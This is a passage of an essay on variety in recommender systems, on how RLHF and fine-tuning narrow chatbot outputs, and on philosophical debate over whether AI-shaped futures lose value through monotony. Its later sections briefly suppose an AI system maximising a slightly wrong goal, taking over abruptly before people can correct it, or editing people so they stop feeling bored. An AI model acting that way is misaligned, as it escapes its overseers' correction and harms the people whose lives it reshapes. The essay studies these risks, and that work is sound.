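But an average can hide people who want opposite things. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) divided 1,859 users of the film site MovieLens by how varied their past ratings were. For six weeks, some saw an extra row of broad recommendations, some also got a slider for adjusting the variety, and others saw no change. Among users with narrow histories, those with the slider logged in 8.3 times a month, compared with 5.7 for those who saw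 no change. A difference remained during the three months after the trial. Among users with varied histories, those with the slider added fewer films to their wishlists, 0.69 per visit compared with 1.03.

Sun and colleagues made many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, it would have been a mistake for a system to simply copy the variety in people's past choices. People with narrow histories may have had the most to gain from a wider selection, while people with varied histories may already have known how to find one.

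### When people's answers conflict

On Sunday, Ines plans to watch seven different films over the week. On Wednesday she chooses to rewatch a thriller she has already seen, and she enjoys it. At the end of the year she wishes she had watched a wider range of films. A system that learns from her has to decide whether to trust her plan, her choice on Wednesday, her enjoyment or her later regret.

Choices have an advantage over survey answers because people usually give something up when they choose, such as a thriller when they pick a documentary. In the MovieLens interviews, a slider for variety was one of the most popular ideas, but people who got one used it less than once on average during the trial. But people tend to choose more variety when they choose everything at once than when they choose one item at a time, so a designer who relies on choices still has to decide which ones show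 how much variety people want.

Enjoyment can show that a plan was a mistake. If Ines wanted variety only because she expected to tire of thrillers, and she doesn't tire of them, the system should let her watch another. But if she values variety across the whole week, her rating of any single evening won't reflect that, so using enjoyment as the final test would rule out structural preferences before anyone had asked about them.

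A considered judgement can cover the whole week. Ines can look at her plan, switches and nightly ratings, and decide whether a varied week was worth the enjoyment she lost. Her judgement may be unreliable, since people can misremember their enjoyment or want to seem cultured. It would be more convincing if she gave the same answer on different days and when the choice was described differently, and kept to it when she had to give something up.

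It seems best to rely on what someone enjoys when she wants variety only for pleasure, and on her considered judgement when she wants it for its own sake. Her choices can then be a test of whether she means what she says. If Ines keeps choosing thrillers, the system could ask whether she has changed her mind or wants help keeping to her plan, instead of assuming either.

Some services already train their systems on what people say as well as what they do. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that adding questionnaire answers to a video recommender's training increased both satisfaction and viewing time. But people's satisfaction with the videos they just watched is very different from their judgement about what kind of life to lead.

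Other methods give people more time to think. In deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, people answer questions, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues with each other and experts, and answer again. Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about the values they would want an AI system to apply when someone asks for advice on a divisive issue such as abortion. The participants then judged whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser. Researchers could use either method to ask how much happiness people would give up for variety, but nobody seems to have tried this.

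### Preferences about a whole civilization

None of these methods can show directly whether people would prefer a civilization of varied lives to one of identical lives. Nobody has lived in both and then chosen between them, and nobody could enjoy the variety across billions of lives the way Ines enjoys a film. A method that learns from examples would need several civilizations that people had judged good, but there has been only one, and nobody chose it as a whole.

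When people compare descriptions of a varied world and a monoculture, they may prefer the varied one partly because its description is longer and more interesting to read. Researchers could ask about smaller cases instead, such as whether a city should spend money on keeping ten theatre traditions alive or on improving the most popular one. But the answers would partly reflect the practical benefits of variety, such as attracting tourists and giving each resident something to enjoy.

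We might not learn much about large cases even from perfect answers about small ones. Suppose someone values four kinds of life twice as much as one kind. Their value could be growing with the square root of the number of kinds, or each doubling of that number could be adding half the value of the first kind. With a million kinds, the square-root rule gives 1,000 times the value of one kind, and the doubling rule about 11 times.

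## What training on human ratings does to the variety of AI output

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of single answers, so chatbots show what can happen to variety when nobody rates it. A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text by training on a vast collection of writing. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request. The developers use these comparisons to build a reward model, which scores individual answers, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This is preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

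### How a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

A chatbot that pursued the highest score and nothing else would answer a given request the same way every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof of what perfect training would produce. If the starting model gives answer y with probability π₀(y), and the reward model scores it r(y), the trained model gives it with probability

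π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people ask for a metaphor about time, and the starting model is equally likely to compare it to a river or to a thief. Of 100 raters, 55 prefer the river. A reward model built in the usual way scores the river higher by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. If β is 1, the trained model chooses the river 55% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, it chooses the river 88% of the time, and if β is 0.05, 98%. At 0.02, the thief comparison, which 45% of raters preferred, appears less than once in 20,000 answers.

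The thief never disappears completely, because the formula gives some probability to every answer that was possible at the start. But the reward is additive, meaning that the river scores the same however often the model has already used it, so only the penalty preserves any variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes the collapse and that the penalty only counteracts it. The penalty also preserves the starting model's mix of answers, so if that model nearly always chose the river, a heavier penalty would make the trained model do the same.

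### Raters' taste for the typical

The river won in that example because slightly more raters liked it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that common answers have an advantage even over equally good ones, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. The mere exposure effect is one of the findings they cite. Leaving out random noise, they write the reward as

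r(y) = quality(y) + α × log π₀(y)

where α measures how strongly raters favour typical text, meaning text to which a base model gives a high probability.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The more typical answer in a pair tended to score higher for helpfulness. Their estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

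With this reward, the formula for the trained model raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose the two metaphors are equally good, but the starting model chooses the river 60% of the time. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6, and the trained model chooses the river 92% of the time.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though, and raters may have had good reason to prefer the more typical one if it was clearer or better organised. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that if the bias is real, collecting more ratings won't remove it. A perfect reward model would exactly reproduce the raters' preference for typical answers.

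### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, gave early evidence that preference training reduces variety. They trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and had it write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05, the summaries were better than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure of variety, based on whether the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. Their first tests on following general instructions also showed no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

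According to the formula, a heavier penalty should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. But when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty weight, β, the summaries became both worse and less varied. The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training may not reach.

Later studies found that much of the narrowing happens before preference training begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish the model after each stage of training. One version learned to reason from examples written by just two other models. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, and preference training removed only another 4%. In a second version, which used examples from more sources, the same two stages removed 38%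 and 23%. The two versions ended up with similar amounts of variety, 38% and 34% of the base model's.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness to the base model. They fine-tuned one on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the subjects they planned to test. That was enough to reveal the model's favourite metaphors for most of those subjects. When they added an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model didn't adopt the comparison and called time a river in 48 of 100 answers. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change this.

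Human ratings are therefore not the only cause, and may not be the main one. But they may also have influenced the earlier stage, because some of the second Olmo version's fine-tuning examples came from GPT-4, which had already been through preference training.

Some of the lost variety was also not worth keeping, because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories in a batch of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

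Shypula et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that preference tuning makes answers less varied in form but preserves their variety of content. Karouzos and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with varied wording but converging meanings. The two findings may differ partly because Shypula et al. measured variety among good answers.

### How alike current models are

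In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced identical mottos when asked to write one for a self-help page.

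Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will score as similar on this scale. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some unusual similarity remained. The river is also an ancient human metaphor, so the researchers ran a small trial to see how varied people's answers would be, but they suspected that most of the "human" answers had come from AI.

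*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem of measuring similarity by asking models for single words. The study tested 105 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, giving each model 96 requests eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word.

People's answers are much more varied. Parikh compared the models' answers with lists that American students had made about twenty years earlier, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 shared categories. For trees, only 31% of the students named an oak first. The main exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. The students were listing as many examples as they could, so the tasks weren't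 identical, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The sameness extends beyond English. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that models' answers were more alike than people's in almost every language it tested. The few exceptions all involved very small models whose text had broken down into gibberish, which the measure counted as variety.

It is less clear whether the problem is getting worse. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When they asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Parikh found that answers had become more conventional in four of six major model families,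 but found no overall trend after separating small models from large ones. Some of Anthropic's recent Claude models had become less conventional.

### What happens to people's own work

If many people take ideas from similar chatbots, their work may become more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this by having 293 people write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

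Stories by writers offered five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher was to want them. The gains went mostly to writers who had done poorly on a creativity test. But the stories by writers with access to AI were more alike. On a 100-point scale, their similarity to the other stories in their group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. Each increase was about a tenth of the range among unaided stories, whose similarity scores spanned 8.1 points.

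The raters' novelty scores rose while the collection became less varied. Both were possible because each rater read only six stories and judged them one by one. A plot can seem fresh to every reader who meets it once, even if dozens of writers have used it. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

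Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) found a similar effect in essays, and their experiment suggests that training on human feedback is a cause. Essays became more alike when people wrote with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained this way, but not when they wrote with GPT-3, an earlier model without that training. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared writers in India and the United States and found that AI suggestions moved the Indian writers towards Western styles.

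Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in an experiment with more than 800 people from over 40 countries. Participants thought of unusual uses for objects after seeing other people's ideas, sometimes mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI ideas made the participants' ideas more varied as a group, though no more creative individually. The task may explain the difference, because people given a story opening build on it, while people shown a list of ideas may try to think of one that isn't there.

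### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy is to ask a chatbot for several answers at once. If five people each ask for a joke about coffee, they may all get the chatbot's most likely joke. But if one person asks for five jokes, the most likely list contains five different ones. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks for such a list along with the probability of each answer.

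*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method raised the variety of poems from 11.4 to 21.9 on a 100-point scale, and that of jokes from 30.0 to 62.5. Most of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list, since a plain request for five jokes scored 58.8. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found the method no better than asking for many answers. An AI judge rated the quality of poems somewhat lower with either kind of list, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Having the model reason first avoided the drop.

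Asking for originality works less well. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of variety more than tripled, and the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be chance. They didn't test whether quality suffered. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian".

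*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested whether asking AI models for variety makes the teaching materials they write less repetitive. With two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the requests reduced the overlap in wording by about a third. The materials were still 66% more repetitive than those written by people, and some of the improvement in mathematics was superficial.

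Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* instead has the model write a random string and use it to choose an answer, as a person might roll a die. This helps the model choose more evenly among answers, but someone still has to decide which answers to include.

### Training for varied answers

Developers can also change what they reward. Jack Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) developed diverse preference optimization, which gathers many answers to a request and trains the model to favour good but rare ones over poor but common ones. They report that the resulting stories were 74.6% more varied than those from standard training and about as likely to win comparisons. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes related methods that give unique answers more weight or reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

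Another option is to score each answer partly by how much it differs from the rest of its batch. Suppose a model writes four jokes, three of them identical. Each joke's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other jokes that differ from it. The three copies have a quality of 0.9 but get a reward of only 0.3 each, because only one of the other three jokes is different. The fourth has a quality of 0.8 and gets the full 0.8. Training would then favor the fourth joke until it was no longer rare. But if the scorer counts a changed word as a new joke, the model can get the same reward with trivial variations.

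*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* instead divides each answer's reward by how often the model gives that answer. The model should then give answers in proportion to their rewards, so two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 would appear about 56% and 44% of the time. This can lower quality more than that example suggests, because a poor answer with a reward of 0.1 would keep appearing too.

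The loss in quality also depends on the task. The study of teaching materials found that fine-tuning smaller models increased variety more than asking for it did, but only 75% of the fine-tuned models' comments on students' work were accurate or relevant enough.

Models can also produce too much variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* shows that some models start out more varied than the human data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of the data, whether it starts too low or too high. Developers who use this method have to choose data that already contains the right amount of variety.

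### Answers for people who disagree

A single score for each answer can hide disagreement among raters. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a collection and found that reward models matched people's ratings less well when the raters disagreed. This matters more for moral and political questions than for metaphors. On a set of conversations about contested topics, the Olmo version that had learned to reason from two models lost 78% of the base model's variety.

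Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) describe three forms of it. A system could set out the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective a user asks for, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's answers covered more cultural knowledge and more kinds of values when it reasoned in several different languages.

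None of these forms treats variety as valuable in itself. If 55% of people prefer the river and 45% prefer the thief, a system that mirrors the population will use both. If everyone comes to prefer the river, the system will use only the river and will still mirror the population.

### From similar answers to similar towns

Suppose people rate possible town designs one at a time, and a future AI system trained on those ratings designs towns for a thousand new settlements. If 51% of raters prefer canals to hills, the gap in reward is about 0.04. With β at 0.005, that gap is enough to give more than 99.9% of the settlements canals. The raters may all have wanted the settlements to differ, but they couldn't express that by rating single towns.

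Chatbots are only weak evidence that this would happen. Each conversation is separate, and someone who wants one metaphor loses little if a stranger gets the same one, so companies have had little reason to prevent repetition. People would be much more likely to notice a thousand identical towns, and the designers could ask them to rate the plans for all the settlements together.

Even among chatbots, how much the answers vary depends partly on training. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. One gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. The other, which had received further training, did so in only seven categories.

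## How much of the future's value depends on variety

Yudkowsky thinks leaving variety out of an AI system's goals could be one of the largest mistakes in designing it. He argues that a mind with all our values except boredom would replay one experience forever, and that almost everything of value would then be lost. He could be wrong about what such a mind would do, whether anyone could correct it, or how bad the result would be. A thousand identical towns might still be very pleasant places to live, so the mistake could turn out to be small.

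### Whether a capable mind would get bored anyway

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky expects repetition because he thinks most minds with a fixed goal would explore briefly and then exploit the best thing they had found. A simple model shows how brief the exploring could be. Suppose a mind has a million hours, and each hour of searching turns up one new experience with a random score between 0 and 1. It can spend its remaining hours repeating the best one. After k searches the best score averages k/(k + 1), so the mind can expect a total of (1,000,000 − k) × k/(k + 1). This is largest when k is 999, so the mind should search for about 0.1% of its time. With a trillion hours, it should search for about a millionth of its time.

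Some of Yudkowsky's readers reply that a capable mind would need something like boredom whatever its goals were. A mind that gets stuck doing the same thing will miss better ways to get what it wants, and science and engineering take a lot of trial and error. One reader gives the example of a gold-mining machine that would never tire of digging but would give up on research that had stopped producing useful results.

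The example supports Yudkowsky more than his critics. The mining machine drops only methods that don't work, and it goes on digging for gold forever. A machine designed to produce the most exciting experience possible would likewise change its methods but keep producing that experience. Yudkowsky imagines an alien civilisation that never stops exploring even though nobody in it has a varied life. The aliens all play the most exciting level of the best video game ever discovered, while machines without consciousness search for a better one.

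Another reader argues that competition would preserve boredom. Spiders and sea urchins seem to tolerate monotony, while parrots and dogs suffer from it. The animals that suffer tend to have larger brains, live longer, and face changing conditions that they have to learn about. If many AI systems competed in a fast-changing world, those that stopped learning would lose. On this view, the replay future could happen only if one system took over so quickly that it never had rivals.

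Competition favors curiosity only when it helps a system compete. Suppose two rival systems learn equally fast, but one also devotes a tenth of its resources to giving people varied lives. The other can use that tenth for growth and may eventually become much larger. So competition might preserve exploration while eliminating the desire for variety for its own sake.

A wish for variety for its own sake can persist when there is nothing left to learn, whereas a drive to explore fades. A system with only a drive to explore would produce plenty of variety early on, when people could most easily check its behaviour, and stop once it had finished exploring.

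### Whether the wish for variety is hard to specify

In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace doubts that human values are so hard to convey. In the usual examples, someone describes a good future but leaves out boredom or consciousness entirely. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. Machine-learning systems trained on many faces rarely make that mistake, so a system trained on many examples of people flourishing might get much closer to human values than a written description would.

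The analogy works less well for variety, because variety isn't a feature of any single face. A system could draw the same flawless face a million times and pass every inspection that looked at one face at a time. Chatbots trained on ratings of single answers already have a milder form of this problem. A chatbot that names an oak nearly every time someone asks for a tree can also list dozens of other trees and explain why people dislike repetition, but its designers still have to make that knowledge affect what it does.

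A comment on *But exactly how complex and fragile* adds that a maximiser will find and exploit the errors in its model of human morality. A model could judge nearly every future correctly and still overrate a few strange ones. A system that searches for the highest score is likely to pick one of those.

Grace also questions whether mistakes would be permanent. They might be if an AI system took over the world abruptly. If AI instead became a growing part of ordinary institutions, people could keep correcting it, much as they use laws and social pressure to correct corporations. The outcome would then depend on whether they could correct it faster than its influence grew.

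Monotony should be one of the easier mistakes to catch because bored people complain, unless the system has also removed their boredom. People may also fail to notice monotony if each of them has a varied life but the differences between their lives have disappeared. For example, someone who has always lived in one canal town may never learn that there are 999 others like it.

### Small errors and complete omissions

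According to Carlsmith, the broader lesson people draw from Yudkowsky's work is that "extreme optimization for a slightly-wrong utility function" tends to lead to a worthless or horrible outcome. The closest he has seen to a formal argument for this is that two goals can agree closely on ordinary options but diverge when the search covers many more.

A planner that aimed only at enjoyment would still produce a fair amount of variety, because people get bored without it. But if the planner could edit people so that they no longer got bored, it might stop producing variety, and people could enjoy a future that had little of it.

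Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because its defenders need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. The argument may also prove too much, since people's values differ from one another too. He imagines utilitarians splitting into factions that each want to fill the universe with a slightly different version of optimal pleasure. If every small difference were ruinous, each faction would find the others' ideal futures nearly worthless. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a machine that only maximized paperclips.

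Omitting variety entirely is more than a small error, but even that need not be ruinous. In the earlier example, a household's agent chooses between activity A, worth 1.0, and activity B, worth 0.9. If the household wants to maximize the average reward plus 0.1 times the entropy of its evening activities, the best plan chooses A about 73% of the time and scores about 1.031. An agent that gave variety half the correct weight would choose A about 88% of the time and score about 1.025. An agent that ignored variety would always choose A and score 1. Halving the weight therefore lowers the score by less than 1%, and omitting variety lowers it by about 3%.

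The household loses little because variety was never worth much to it. The replayed experience could contain plenty of pleasure and love, so Yudkowsky must think that these are worth very little without variety.

### What different theories imply

Forethought points out that the total view can favour a monoculture. On that view, the replay future may lose nothing. If so, a designer who made the system value variety would make the future worse. Baum and Owe suggest that variety might have a small weight. In that case, leaving it out would be a mistake but not a disaster. For example, if full variety adds 2% to a world's value, a monoculture of the best lives is less than 2% short of the ideal.

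On the Saturation View, where each kind of experience can contribute only so much value, the replay future would achieve a tiny share of what is possible. The same might be true of many futures that Yudkowsky would welcome. MacAskill makes this point in reply to Grace in the follow-up to the Forethought paper. He argues that a future of joyful and highly diverse lives could still miss most of the possible value if all those lives were human or inspired by human ones, with no alien or AI forms of life. If humanlike experiences accounted for a thousandth of the map's value, such a future could be worth at most about 0.1% of the maximum.

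Giving an AI system human boredom wouldn't fix this. Human boredom makes people want new songs and friends, and an endless supply of those might satisfy it without producing an experience that no human could have.

A tiny share of the maximum could still be wonderful. On a map with a trillion trillion equally valuable kinds of experience, a thousandth of the map is worth a billion trillion times as much as a single kind. Grace suspects an imperfectly aligned future might strike us as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one we could have imagined. Such a future counts as having lost almost everything only if we compare it with the theoretical maximum rather than with the replay future.

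A narrow target is not always hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

Someone unsure which theory is right has a reason to favour variety. Suppose a monoculture scores 100 on the total view and 1 on a theory that prizes variety, while a varied future scores 90 on the total view and 100 on the other theory. If we weight each score by how likely we think the theory is to be right, the varied future is better unless we are more than about 91% confident in the total view. But this assumes that the two theories' scores are on the same scale, and it is unclear how anyone could establish that.

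### Why separate choices could produce too little variety

MacAskill also suggests that variety could be a moral public good. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses this term for things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Each person may care too little to pay for them alone, even though everyone would prefer that they all paid.

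Suppose each of the thousand settlements can have canals, which its residents value at 10, or a design that no other settlement has, which they value at 9. Everyone also adds 0.01 for each kind of settlement in the world beyond the first. If all the settlements have canals, everyone's total is 10. A settlement that switched alone would lose 1 and gain 0.01, so none switches. But if 999 settlements switched and one kept its canals, the extra kinds would be worth 9.99 to everyone. People in the settlements that switched would have 18.99, and people in the one with canals would have 19.99.

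Each settlement would prefer to keep its own canals while others give theirs up, which makes a voluntary agreement difficult. Forethought finds this free-rider problem surprisingly hard to escape, even with very advanced technology. People might even alter themselves to stop valuing the shared good, in this case variety, and then keep their canals without guilt.

Forethought tentatively suggests spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. The result in the example also depends on the number of participants. With only fifty settlements, the extra kinds would be worth at most 0.49 to each person, too little to make up for losing the canals.

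The result also depends on how much people care about variety elsewhere. If they valued each extra kind at 0.001 instead of 0.01, those who switched would end up with 9.999, slightly less than they started with. Nobody seems to have measured how much people would give up for variety they will never see. There is also no shortage of variety to correct if people would choose different lives anyway.

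### What "preserve" could mean

People who agree that variety is worth preserving may still want to preserve different things. They could protect existing forms of life, protect people's ability to create new ones, or try to ensure that every good kind of experience occurs somewhere.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to them, as a woman might value her grandmother's ring. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen doesn't treat this bias as absolute. He also thinks we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

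Cohen's bias protects valuable things whether or not they add variety. It would even be a reason to keep a pleasant monoculture that already existed. The bias can also conflict with covering as many kinds as possible. By Weitzman's measure, Danish, Norwegian and Basque have a diversity of 11. If an invented language at a distance of 10 from both Danish and Basque replaced Norwegian, diversity would rise to 20. Someone who wanted to cover more kinds would have a reason to make the change even if the new language was no better than Norwegian. Cohen's bias would be a reason to keep Norwegian even if the new language was better.

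Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who aim for the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by valuing a thing's history for its own sake. Centuries of Norwegian poetry would then be a reason not to replace the language, though a large enough gain could outweigh it. Sass allows that we may have stronger reasons to preserve historic things than to bring about more of them.

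Protecting the ability to create new forms of life requires spare resources and people who are free to experiment and want to. A civilisation could preserve every existing language and custom and still lose this ability if nobody wanted to try anything new.

These aims can conflict over a community that wants no novelty. Five thousand villagers might farm and pray as their ancestors did, and hope their descendants will do the same for ten thousand years. Cohen's view gives us a reason to let their way of life continue because it exists and is valuable. *Placed* (Switzer, 2023) takes up Cohen's idea in an argument about decolonizing philosophy. The idea naturally appeals to people attached to a particular place, because outsiders have often pushed them aside for something supposedly better.

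Someone who wants to cover the range of good experiences has less reason to keep the village going. On the Saturation View, the villagers' experiences would still count toward that range after the last villager died. New lives of the same kind would add no more than equally good lives of a rarer kind, and might add less. But if everyone else is chasing novelty, nobody else wants the villagers' kind of life, so it may itself be rare.

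A civilisation with whole galaxies to use could leave the villagers their valley and build new things elsewhere. But some of the village's children might still want to leave. Helping them go would protect their ability to create something new, but the tradition might not survive intact unless they were held back. It seems better to let them leave, since other people's love of a tradition is a poor reason to confine them. But the village may then die out, and something valuable would be lost.

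### Planned variety and free choice

A right to leave lets people's choices determine which ways of life survive. In its criticism of MacAskill, Cosmos Institute argues that the variety that matters is a by-product of such choices. It cites Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought that uniform circumstances hold back even the freest people, and John Stuart Mill, who thought that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit a person. Societies find out by letting people try different lives. The institute also draws on Karl Popper's point that if knowledge grows, we can't know now what we will only learn later. So nobody can yet draw up a complete list of the lives worth living.

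This is a good reason not to let a planner assign people to different kinds of life. But if variety matters because people learn from it, it matters only while they have something left to learn. The same is true of the variety produced by a drive to explore. If everyone's experiments led them to the same best life, they might all freely choose it and stop experimenting.

Mill could answer that people have different temperaments, so no single life is best for everyone. That is true now, but if future people could choose their temperaments, or make copies of whichever digital mind enjoyed its life most, free choices could remove those differences too. MacAskill's argument about public goods concerns this kind of future, in which people converge on a monoculture that nobody planned. Free choices can already make people's work more alike, as they did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where nobody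 had to use the AI's ideas.

People who saw this coming could agree to encourage variety without deciding in advance what form it should take. For example, the thousand settlements could each pay a tax of 0.002, in the same units as their enjoyment, for every other settlement with the same design, and share the proceeds equally. If they all had canals, each would pay about 2, so switching to a new design would be worth the loss of 1. They would stop switching when about half of them still had canals, because the tax on canals would have fallen to about 1. Someone would still have to decide which designs counted as the same, because otherwise a settlement could avoid the tax by painting its bridges a different colour.
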